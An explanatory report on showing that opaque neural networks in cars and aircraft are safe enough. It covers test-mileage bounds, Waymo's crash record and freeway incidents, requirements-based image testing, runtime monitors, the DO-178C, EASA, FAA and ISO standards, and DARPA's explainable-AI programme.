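Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also wrote, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that the dependability required of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate that dependability rigorously. Littlewood later wrote, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels of dependability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

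### Why a clean record loses value

The formula applies to one fixed set of weights. Because retraining can change any behaviour, the count of hours strictly must restart with each new version. Suppose a company has 4,000 cars driving day and night and retrains the network every three months. Each version then collects about 8.8 million hours. Even with no failures, the company can only claim a failure rate below 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 34 times York's limit. Engineers can argue that the new version is much like the old one, but negative flips make that argument risky.

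Correlated inputs are a problem too. If testers take 100 frames from each of 100 drives and the detector makes no mistakes, the formula gives an error rate below 0.03%. But if the frames from each drive are nearly identical, the testers have effectively run only 100 trials, and the bound is 3%. Testing with a large fleet has the same weakness when many cars with the same network drive the same streets.

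The bound also holds only under the test conditions. If electric scooters become common after the test, pedestrians' surroundings change and the old result may not apply. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant probability of failure and noted that a changing one would require even more testing.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

The best evidence from real roads comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of 1,026. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 55, which implies about three instead of 58.

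Luck cannot plausibly explain such a difference. With three observed crashes, the 95% upper limit on the true average is about eight, which would still be a reduction of about 87%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently found a 68% lower crash rate, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The 68% figure does not contradict Waymo's higher one, because it includes crashes without injuries.

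None of these results required inspecting the network's weights, so testing from the outside can clearly show that a car is safer than a human driver in the places where it has driven. York's limit is far stricter. If Waymo's cars averaged 20 miles per hour, which is only a guess, they drove for about 13.6 million hours. Even with no crashes, that could only have shown that the crash rate was below about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 22 times York's limit.

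The record also covers the whole car, including its maps, hand-written code and successive software versions, so it does not show that any one network is safe. The record depends on where the cars drove as well. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. An earlier edition of Waymo's safety hub compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets, which provides little evidence about safety on freeways.

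### The closed lanes

*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

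Waymo told the Associated Press that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in its crash statistics, even though workers were present in these zones.

Waymo already knew that its cars had to stay out of closed work zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents on 18 May had led to restrictions and corrective actions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that the company filed a federal recall report in June, describing more than a dozen incursions, and resumed freeway service later in the year. The cars then entered closed work zones again, so they still did not reliably meet a known requirement.

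A dozen incursions in 270 million miles is roughly one per 20 million miles. Most of those miles contained no freeway work zone, so the useful figure would be the number of incursions per closure the cars encountered. That rate could be much worse.

The traffic break is a better candidate for an unforeseen requirement. Developers can easily list lane closures and red lights, but they might not think of patrol cars that hold back traffic on an open freeway. Waymo may well have had a requirement for this, though, and an outside observer cannot tell a requirement that developers forgot from one that the car fails to meet. The incidents also do not show that a neural network caused the behavior, because an outdated map or an error in hand-written planning code could have the same effect.

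Potter reports that before the department lifts the ban, it wants Waymo to prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Driving another 100 million miles on city streets would not prove that the cars meet these requirements.

### Images made to fit a requirement

Requirements-based testing derives tests from the requirements instead of relying on miles driven. With a camera, the hard part is getting enough images of the situation a requirement describes. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make them.

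Their requirements all have the form "if this is in the image, then the network shall do that". For example, if a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. A program first labels the existing training images with the terms in the requirements, such as "in the same lane". For driving scenes, it derives the labels from a map of the objects and their positions. For photographs of animals, it asks another AI model questions such as whether the animal has feathers. For each requirement, the researchers then select the images that satisfy the "if" part and use them to adapt the generator. The adapted generator produces new images of the same situation, and the network passes if its output meets a simple check, which in the driving example is that acceleration is not above zero.

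The "then" part applies to every image, so nobody has to work out the correct answer for each one. The driving requirements are also deliberately weak. Virginia's traffic code prohibits following too closely, and 10 metres is closer than any distance it could allow. The network only has to avoid accelerating and need not brake. Any true failure is therefore a breach of the law, but a network could pass every test and still follow too closely.

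The researchers wrote 23 requirements for four sets of images. Nineteen of these concerned handwritten digits, portraits and simulated driving. The researchers generated 1,000 images for each of the 19 and repeated this ten times. The networks failed at least some tests for 17 of them. The other four requirements concerned animals in everyday photographs, where three well-known classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. In one failure, the classifiers labelled a moth sitting on a daisy as a flower.

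Two of the driving requirements produced many failures that had little to do with the network. One required the network to slow down if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The failed images showed red lights, but they were too far away for a driver to brake yet. The researchers suggest adding a distance to the requirement, such as 25 metres. The other required the network to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. All 30 failed images that the researchers inspected showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the error came from the image generator rather than the network. After they removed some misleading images from the generator's training data, only one test in 1,000 failed.

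The second case affects how to read the paper's headline figure, that false positives stayed below 11.5%. This is a share of all tests, not of the failures. For the green light, false positives made up 11.3% of tests, although every failure inspected was a false positive. A team using the method should look at the failed images before retraining.

RBT4DNN clearly links each test to a requirement and, for driving, even to a section of the traffic code. Mileage does not provide this link, and the method would suit the problem of closed lanes. Testers can no longer use structural coverage to decide when to stop testing, but with RBT4DNN they can at least see which requirements they have covered. However, the generator learns from existing images, in this case from a single simulated town, so it is unlikely to produce wheelchair users if the data contain none. A pass rate of 99.7% also does not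 mean that the network fails in 0.3% of such situations on the road, because the generated images do not reflect how often each situation occurs there. The method also can only test requirements that someone has written.

### What a monitor has to guarantee

If tests cannot show that a network is safe enough by itself, engineers can add a runtime monitor and a fallback for when the monitor raises an alarm. This appears to reduce the testing needed. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 10,000, the two together fail at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. To support the figure for the network, testers need only 30,000 hours without a dangerous error, which 100 cars could drive in under two weeks.

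The second figure is harder to verify. By the same formula, the monitor must catch 30,000 dangerous errors without missing one. At one error per 10,000 hours, the network would take 300 million hours to make that many, the same amount of testing the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary. Engineers can provoke errors artificially, but they must then argue that these errors resemble those that occur on the road.

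Engineers could instead test the network and the monitor separately and assume that the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli warned against this assumption for software that takes a vote among several versions of a program. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and far more errors coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Testing can miss this dependence. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for three voting versions, when the true rate is several hundred times higher. They could make the same mistake with a monitor that uses the same camera as the network, or learned from the same images, because fog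 may cause both to fail.

Some monitors are simple enough to trace in the usual way. A few lines of code can reject dark images by comparing each frame's average brightness with a required minimum. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024) point out in *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* that without clear specifications of this kind, engineers cannot trace a safety requirement to the training data or the monitor. Monitors can also show that the world has changed and a network needs retraining. But the brightness monitor will not flag an image in which the detector misses a pedestrian in broad daylight.

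The monitor thus needs its own safety requirement, which must specify which errors the monitor has to catch, what share it may miss, and how quickly it must react for the fallback to work. The requirement must also limit false alarms. Suppose a network gives a dangerous answer in one situation out of 10,000, and a monitor catches 99% of these but also rejects 1% of the safe answers. In a million situations, it will catch 99 dangerous answers and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If the fallback is hard braking, each false alarm causes the ghost braking that SMIRK's developers listed as a hazard.

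The fallback has to be safe in the situation where the car uses it. Stopping may be the right response on a quiet street, but a car that stops inside a freeway work zone is still in the workers' way.

### Tempe again

The system involved in the 2018 Tempe crash had several safeguards, none of which worked. The NTSB found that whenever Uber's software reclassified the woman with the bicycle, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The software identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, more than four seconds after first detecting her. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before acting in such an emergency because it was worried about false alarms.

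The main fallback was a human operator, who was looking at her phone. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but Uber disabled it while Uber's software was driving. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

Missing requirements explain this sequence better than an unreadable network does. The car could have avoided her without the right label if it had been required to brake for anything on a collision course and to keep track of where an object had been when its label changed. Engineers could have traced both requirements to ordinary code. The one-second delay and the missing allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk were also design decisions that people could have read and questioned. Opacity may explain one part of the sequence, the changing labels.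 If a trained network produced them, nobody could have pointed to the weights responsible.

A single test with someone pushing a bicycle across an open road would probably have exposed the problem. But testers who worked only from Uber's requirements would have had no reason to run it, and RBT4DNN could not have generated it without a requirement's "if" part. Unlike requirements-based testing, driving on public roads has the great advantage of not depending on a list of requirements, but it puts the public at risk, as when the Uber car killed a woman during a test drive.

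## What do aviation and automotive standards accept?

Aviation authorities accept software whose internal workings nobody has examined if a failure would do little harm. They expect more evidence at higher design assurance levels (DALs), up to level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Automotive standards use a different scale and don't exclude neural networks from any level of it.

### DO-178C, level by level

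DO-178C predates most deep learning. Its committee finished it in November 2011 (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts DO-178C as a way to get software approved. An applicant who chooses it should satisfy all the objectives for the software's level, though Level E has none. The table lists the objectives that matter most for a neural network.

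| Objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements trace to system requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests cover the high-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low-level requirements exist and trace to high-level ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source code traces to low-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
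| Tests reach every statement in the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests reach every outcome of each decision | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | Yes | No | No | No |

Level D requires no tracing below the high-level requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) reviewed the level D objectives in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* and concluded that a team can meet all those that apply to a neural network. The team has to write high-level requirements in words, link them to the system's requirements, and test the finished program with both normal and abnormal inputs, but it does not have to show what the weights do.

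DO-178C allows separate files of settings, such as configuration tables, which change what a program does without changing its code. A team could declare the weights to be such a file, but it would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, even at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network. They propose treating the trained network as the low-level requirements instead, because programmers can write code directly from its arithmetic. Nobody can read these requirements, but at level D nobody has to check them.

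### A network that recommends altitudes

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, tried out the FAA approval process with a level D function. The function, Recommended Cruise Level, is the compact network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. It is level D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision. Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the goal was to test the certification path itself (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

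The FAA handles novel cases through issue papers, which record how an applicant will show compliance when existing methods do not fit. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins began with a white paper describing the network's architecture, its operational design domain (ODD), and the test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements. The paper also described the training data, how Collins had collected and prepared them, and the tools and settings used in training.

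The two sides worked on the case for more than a year. They agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper under project number SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment.

None of the listed evidence links a requirement to particular weights, but the evidence does go beyond the level D objectives, which do not mention training data. In practice, the FAA accepted a black box whose origin Collins had documented.

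The case is weaker evidence for other networks. An issue paper settles how an applicant can show compliance but does not approve a product. Collins also had an existing algorithm that could supply correct answers for comparison, whereas no algorithm can do this for camera images. The published accounts come largely from Collins, where Ford and one of Bezzecchi's co-authors work.

### Two networks in place of a trace

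At level C, a team has to argue that something else serves the purpose of the objectives it cannot meet, and DO-178C gives it little help. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implicit in the standard and found its warrants, the reasons why the evidence supports a conclusion, difficult to discern.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) attempts such an argument for a network that reads airport signs while an aircraft taxis. If the system only informs the pilot, it needs level D. The paper assigns level C to a version that warns or brakes when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. Fully autonomous taxiing would need level A or B.

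The level C version runs two networks side by side, developed by different people. One has a 19-layer core, runs in MATLAB and was trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The other has a 50-layer core, runs in Python and was trained on images from X-Plane. A monitor written in ordinary code marks the output as invalid if the networks identify different signs or their bounding boxes are too far apart.

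The team examined 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. It met 14 directly and four by testing the network instead of the finished code. The other five include tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones and reaching every statement in the code. The team justified these five by pointing to the second network and the monitor. It argued that nobody knows what either network has learned, but two such different networks are unlikely to have learned the same mistake.

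That may be true, but the team does not report how often both networks misread the same sign. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The monitor is also lenient. It accepts two boxes if the area they share is at least 32% of the total area they cover, so boxes of equal size can pass even if less than half of each overlaps the other. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, rather than deriving it from a hazard. The exact position may matter little for reading a sign, but an assessor would want to see an argument for that.

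The team used data to supply part of the missing trace. It wrote requirements for the images, such as which weather they should show, and tagged each image with the requirements it meets. A program counted 228 images with fair weather, 108 with rain, 96 with fog and 48 with snow. These add up to 480, but the set contains 552 images, so 72 seem to have no weather tag. A reviewer can find such a gap in minutes, which is an advantage of tracing to data.

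### How EASA assures the learning process

The FAA is learning from individual projects, whereas EASA began by writing guidance. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Applicants can already use the paper's objectives in their projects, although EASA does not consider it definitive guidance.

Its main idea is learning assurance, a set of planned actions that give confidence that errors in a data-driven learning process have been found and corrected. The trained model must satisfy its requirements at a stated level of performance and generalize to new inputs.

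Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, and then up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V, which produces a W-shaped process:

1. Engineers write requirements for the ML component and its data.
2. They collect, check and label the data, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
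3. They train the model.
4. They verify the trained model on independent data.
5. They convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft and check that this has not changed its behaviour.
6. They test the component as part of the whole system.

The fifth step is necessary because engineers train networks with powerful computers and tools that may be unsuitable for an aircraft. From that point on, much of the work is ordinary software development. An assessor can also use the records to trace a model version back to its raw data.

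But they don't link a requirement to a part of the network. Dmitriev and colleagues compared the level C objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance and found nothing in the guidance equivalent to those for tracing low-level requirements or for statement coverage. EASA has other objectives instead. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one is a measurable bound on generalisation, which limits how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it.

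EASA also separates the explanations developers need from those users need. Developers and certifiers need enough information to find faults and justify the model's behaviour. Pilots and air traffic controllers need to understand an output in time to act on it. For the sign reader, a developer might study a heatmap of the pixels that influenced an answer, while a pilot might only need to know that fog has made the answer doubtful. If full insight into the model is not possible, EASA expects other safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

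Opacity therefore does not rule out a network, but EASA limits where engineers can use one. At first, it will accept only models trained offline with labelled examples, and only in applications whose ML components contain no items at level A or B. It also does not lower a network's level simply because the network is part of a larger system.

This could be a problem for the runway sign reader, whose developers assign level D to each network inside a level C system. They could reply that the lower level depends on a second network and a monitor, which is an established argument for conventional systems.

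EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. EASA (2026) lists the steps in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act |
| 3 June 2026 | A proposed third issue of the concept paper |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation in September 2026.

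EASA acknowledges in its conference paper that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements. It also suggests that an AI-based tool used by an aviation organisation may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

For example, an engineer could use an opaque program to draft test cases and then check every one. The exception would be of little use for a sign reader in a moving aircraft, because nobody could independently check each answer before the aircraft acted on it.

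### The draft standard and the FAA's objection

SAE International and EUROCAE, whose joint committee wrote the Statement of Concerns, are preparing a standard that both regulators might recognise, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. It follows the same W-shaped process as EASA's guidance. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue covers only supervised models that do not change in service. The first issue goes up to level C, so engineers cannot use it if their hazard assessment results in level A or B.

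The committee describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is risky because a network can reach every required score and still fail for several seconds in a row, as with York's lane detector. The draft also requires engineers to limit unintended behaviour at the level of the whole system, so a good score alone would not be enough.

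Publication has taken longer than planned. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments until mid-September, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The document with worked use cases is planned for June 2027, so early users may have to apply the standard without examples.

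The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a model and not on evaluating the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which the FAA expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence. Applied to the network that recommends altitudes, they would raise questions like these:

| Characteristic | Question |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do the recommendations match the expected ones in the data? |
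| Behaviour | What does the network recommend inside its ODD, and what does it do outside it? |
| Expected error | How large an error is likely in use? |
| Level of confidence | How sure can engineers be, statistically, that an output is good? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the recommendation change if an input changes slightly? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover all valid inputs? |

The FAA has a point, because two networks with almost identical development records can behave differently. But engineers can measure nearly all of these characteristics from outside the network. With the FAA's approach, an assessor would learn more about what the network does, but not which part of it fulfils a requirement. For a network that uses camera images, testing enough situations would also remain a problem.

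The objection is consistent with the FAA's wider strategy. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) says that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, which does not readily hold for AI. The FAA nevertheless wants to keep existing methods wherever they are adequate and start with low-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which adapts in service. Existing regulations can accommodate new kinds of evidence because they require a system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard.

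*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published by the FAA in 2026, suggests that existing methods will not be enough for critical systems. It reports on a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024, reviews ways to verify learned systems and supervise them in operation, and recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

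### An argument for level A

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, explore what could replace the usual objectives at the strictest level. The FAA sponsored their work, but it is not FAA policy. They use the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as another way to show compliance. Engineers have to argue that a product has three properties:

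- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- **Correctness:** the implementation does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity deals with unintended functions. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot always find these functions by tracing parts of a neural network back to requirements.

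Their example is a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each supply images to a separate network, which estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A flight management system combines the estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

The high-level requirement is that the network shall compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's when it receives a filtered image. It sets no limit on the error, so a network that was always wrong by 20 degrees would arguably meet it. The low-level requirement is that the training data must include all known natural variations that can affect the output. It traces to the hazard of misleading steering data and to a set of images.

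To show innocuity, the researchers have engineers list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, instead of searching it for unwanted parts. The engineers then write a requirement to address each failure, either for the network or for the equipment that uses its output. The researchers conclude that if every failure has a safeguard, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

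This reasoning is valid only if the list is complete, and Paul and colleagues admit that completeness is hard to prove. For example, one of their safeguards requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. If the networks make the same mistake, their estimates will agree and the system won't announce a failure.

Darkness could cause such a shared mistake. The example is based on an existing network whose mean squared error was four to six times higher at night than in the other conditions. If all three cameras used that network, they might all give poor estimates during the same night landing.

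### What the car standards require

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics or software malfunction. Its grades, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), run from A (least strict) to D (strictest), the opposite order from aviation's. Engineers set the ASIL by considering how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how well people could avoid the harm.

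At every ASIL, engineers must link each safety requirement to its source, to whatever fulfils it at the next level down, and to its verification. Only functions rated below ASIL A are exempt, so a safety function in a car cannot get an exemption like the one aviation allows at level D.

ISO 26262 is more flexible about methods. It recommends measures of code coverage that become stricter as the ASIL rises, but a team may use a different method if it can justify the choice. A team can therefore replace code coverage, which is not informative for a neural network. But this flexibility does not provide a way to review a design that nobody can read, which is why Salay and Czarnecki found most of the standard's verification methods unusable for such a network.

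The standard also does not fit the way a network usually fails. A detector may miss a child because its training images contained too few children, even though no component has broken and the code runs as the programmers intended.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise when a function's specification or performance is insufficient. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual posture, that could turn a weakness into a hazard. They can then improve the function, restrict its use, or add a safeguard.

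The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios directly. For the unknown ones, they use methods such as long test drives and randomly varied simulations, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Once a developer knows that someone may push a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk, as in Tempe, it can trace the hazard to this triggering condition and to a test without inspecting the inside of the network. Unknown scenarios are harder because they bring back the problem of how many hours of driving are enough.

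ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, directly addresses AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard is ready. It connects ISO 26262, which covers faults, with ISO 21448, which covers insufficient performance.

Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements, then use the component's requirements to set requirements for the data. They combine test results, safety analyses and plans for monitoring the car after release into an assurance argument. This process resembles EASA's learning assurance and AMLAS. The specification sets no general pass mark, so each developer has to justify the error rate it considers safe. Salay and colleagues found that safety cases for automated driving lacked this justification.

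### What replaces the trace to code

| Document | What engineers provide instead of a trace to code | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C at level D | Tests of the high-level requirements | Software whose failure has minor effects |
| FAA issue paper for Collins | Tests, plus descriptions of the network, its ODD, its data and its training | One advisory function at level D |
| EASA's guidance | Records of data and training, and evidence of performance on new inputs | At first, no items at level A or B |
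| Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | A controlled learning process and performance thresholds | Up to level C |
| Overarching Properties | An argument that every identified failure has a safeguard | Research example at level A |
| ISO 26262 | Other methods, if the team can justify them | ASIL A to D |
| ISO 21448 | Tests of known scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Hazards without a malfunction |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data requirements and an assurance argument | AI in safety-related car systems |

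Aviation and automotive standards accept similar evidence but differ in how critical a function it can support. EASA and the draft aviation standard allow neural networks only up to level C, whereas automotive standards don't exclude them from any ASIL. A car maker may use a neural network to detect pedestrians for emergency braking, even though a missed pedestrian or a false alarm could kill someone.

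Aviation is stricter partly because an airliner carries many more people and can't pull over when a system seems unreliable. Aircraft makers also need a regulator's approval before a design enters service, whereas car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles. But a detector that engineers can't interpret is no easier to justify in a car. Aviation's limit lets its regulators postpone deciding what evidence would be enough for a network whose mistakes can kill, while car makers already have to decide this in their safety cases.

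## What did DARPA's explainable AI programme do and find?

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid researchers to make neural networks less opaque, whereas aviation and automotive standards mostly let engineers work around the opacity. From 2017 to 2021, 11 teams in its explainable AI programme (XAI) built systems that explain their outputs, and about 12,700 people took part in studies of whether the explanations helped. If explanations could restore the link between a requirement and the inside of a network, a programme of this size should have produced some sign of it, but DARPA designed XAI for users of AI systems, who need different things from an explanation than safety assessors do.

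### What DARPA wanted

Early AI programs reasoned with rules and symbols, so they could list the steps that led to an answer. But they were expensive to build and often failed outside the laboratory. Machine learning worked much better, though it did not provide a list of steps.

In its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA asked for research on explaining learned models to an "end user" who depends on a system's decisions. DARPA wanted this user to understand individual decisions, know the system's strengths and weaknesses, and be able to predict its future behaviour. It also hoped users could correct the system's mistakes, but thought this was beyond most machine learning of the time.

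The teams could work on two kinds of problem. In data analysis, a system picks out events of interest from large collections of video, text and other data, and an intelligence analyst decides which ones to pursue. Such systems raise many false alarms, so the analyst needs to know why the system chose an event. In autonomy, a simulated vehicle such as a drone learns by trial and error to carry out missions. Its operator reviews what it did and decides which missions to give it next.

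DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods are usually the hardest to explain. David Gunning, who created the programme, showed applicants a chart that ranked deep learning best for accuracy and decision trees best for explainability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) labels the explainability scale "notional", so the chart illustrated DARPA's assumption rather than measured results. Gunning expected to pay each team between $800,000 and $2 million a year. At those rates, 11 teams would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years.

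Work began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that five of the 11 teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

### Neurons with names

One of DARPA's three strategies, deep explanation, changes how a neural network learns so that parts of it correspond to things people can name. A team led by Raytheon BBN Technologies used it for a system that answers questions about images. The team matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When the network identifies a bicycle, the system generates a sentence based on which of these neurons were active, for instance that the object is a bicycle because it has two wheels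 and handlebars. It also highlights the parts of the image that mattered most, retrieves similar training examples and gives reasons for rejecting other answers.

This comes closer to a trace than anything else in the programme, because it connects a concept to a place in the network. If a pedestrian detector had a neuron for legs, an engineer could check what happens when a parked car hides the legs. But naming some neurons does not show what the others do. Gunning and Aha do not report what share of the network the team could name.

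### Models people can read

The second strategy was to train interpretable models, whose structure people can read. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas used tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees, to recognise activities in cooking videos. "Tractable" means that a computer can calculate the probabilities a model implies in a practical amount of time.

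A very small model of this kind, with invented numbers, could look like this:

| Knife in use | Food on the board | Probability that someone is slicing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| Yes | No | 0.20 |
| No | Yes | 0.05 |
| No | No | 0.01 |

If the video clearly shows a knife in use but the probability of food on the board is only 0.7, the model gives slicing a probability of 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.69. Anyone who thinks 0.20 is too high can find and change it, and the Dallas team's interface let users correct the model and suggest other explanations. An assessor could trace a requirement to a row of this table.

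However, something still has to detect the knife in the pixels. The Dallas team also developed ways to combine its logic models with neural networks. In such a combination, the readable logic model may depend on an unreadable network, which is Salay and Czarnecki's grounding problem again.

### A simpler model of a black box

In model induction, researchers leave the original network unchanged, experiment with it and fit a simpler model to its behaviour. A team led by the company Charles River Analytics did this for several systems, including a pedestrian detector. The team's software, CAMEL, departs from pure model induction by first looking inside the network to find how it represents concepts that a user has defined. It then adds or removes each concept and records how the output changes. It uses the results to build a model of causes and effects, which it presents to the user as a narrative.

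Suppose a detector finds 90 out of 100 pedestrians. With the concept "head" removed it still finds 88, but with "legs" removed it finds only 45. The causal model would show that legs matter far more, which would help engineers choose tests, such as pedestrians whose legs are hidden behind parked cars. But the model contains only the concepts that somebody has defined, so if the detector relied on shadows and nobody had included them, shadows would not appear in the narrative.

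A simple model can also match a network closely and still hide its most dangerous fault. For example, the two-neuron collision timer warns too late or not at all below 10 metres per second. Suppose engineers test it at random distances up to 100 metres and random speeds up to 30 metres per second, then describe it with the rule "alert if the collision is less than four seconds away". The rule matches the network's output in about 97% of trials. In the other 3%, the network fails to warn of a collision. A more detailed rule with a separate branch for low speeds would expose the fault, but engineers satisfied with 97% would have no reason to look for one.

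### How the teams tested explanations

DARPA mainly wanted to know whether explanations help people, which requires experiments with people. The table shows how DARPA's measures apply to a pilot who uses a system that reads runway signs.

| Measure | What an experiment would ask |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Does the pilot find the explanation clear and useful? |
| Mental model | Can the pilot predict which signs the system will misread? |
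| Task performance | Does the pilot take fewer wrong turns with the explanation? |
| Appropriate trust | Does the pilot accept correct readings and reject wrong ones? |
| Correctability (optional) | Can the pilot find and correct the system's errors? |

Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the first evaluations, in 2018. Some participants used the explainable system with full, partial or no explanations, while others used the best available non-explainable system. Comparing results with and without explanations shows the effect of the explanations. Comparing the explainable system without explanations to the non-explainable system shows whether making a model explainable reduced its accuracy.

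DARPA planned to test all the teams on common problems in the second phase. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the programme's managers and evaluator, the agency dropped this plan because exploring many approaches in many fields seemed more valuable. The evaluators instead scored how well each team had designed its user studies. This made sense for research but makes the methods hard to rank. If heatmaps helped people with bird photographs and narratives helped them with a video game, those results would not show which would work better for a pedestrian detector.

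About 10,800 of the 12,700 participants, or 85%, worked through a study unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. Studies with online workers can show whether an explanation is clear, but they are weaker evidence about pilots or safety engineers, who know the field and have more at stake.

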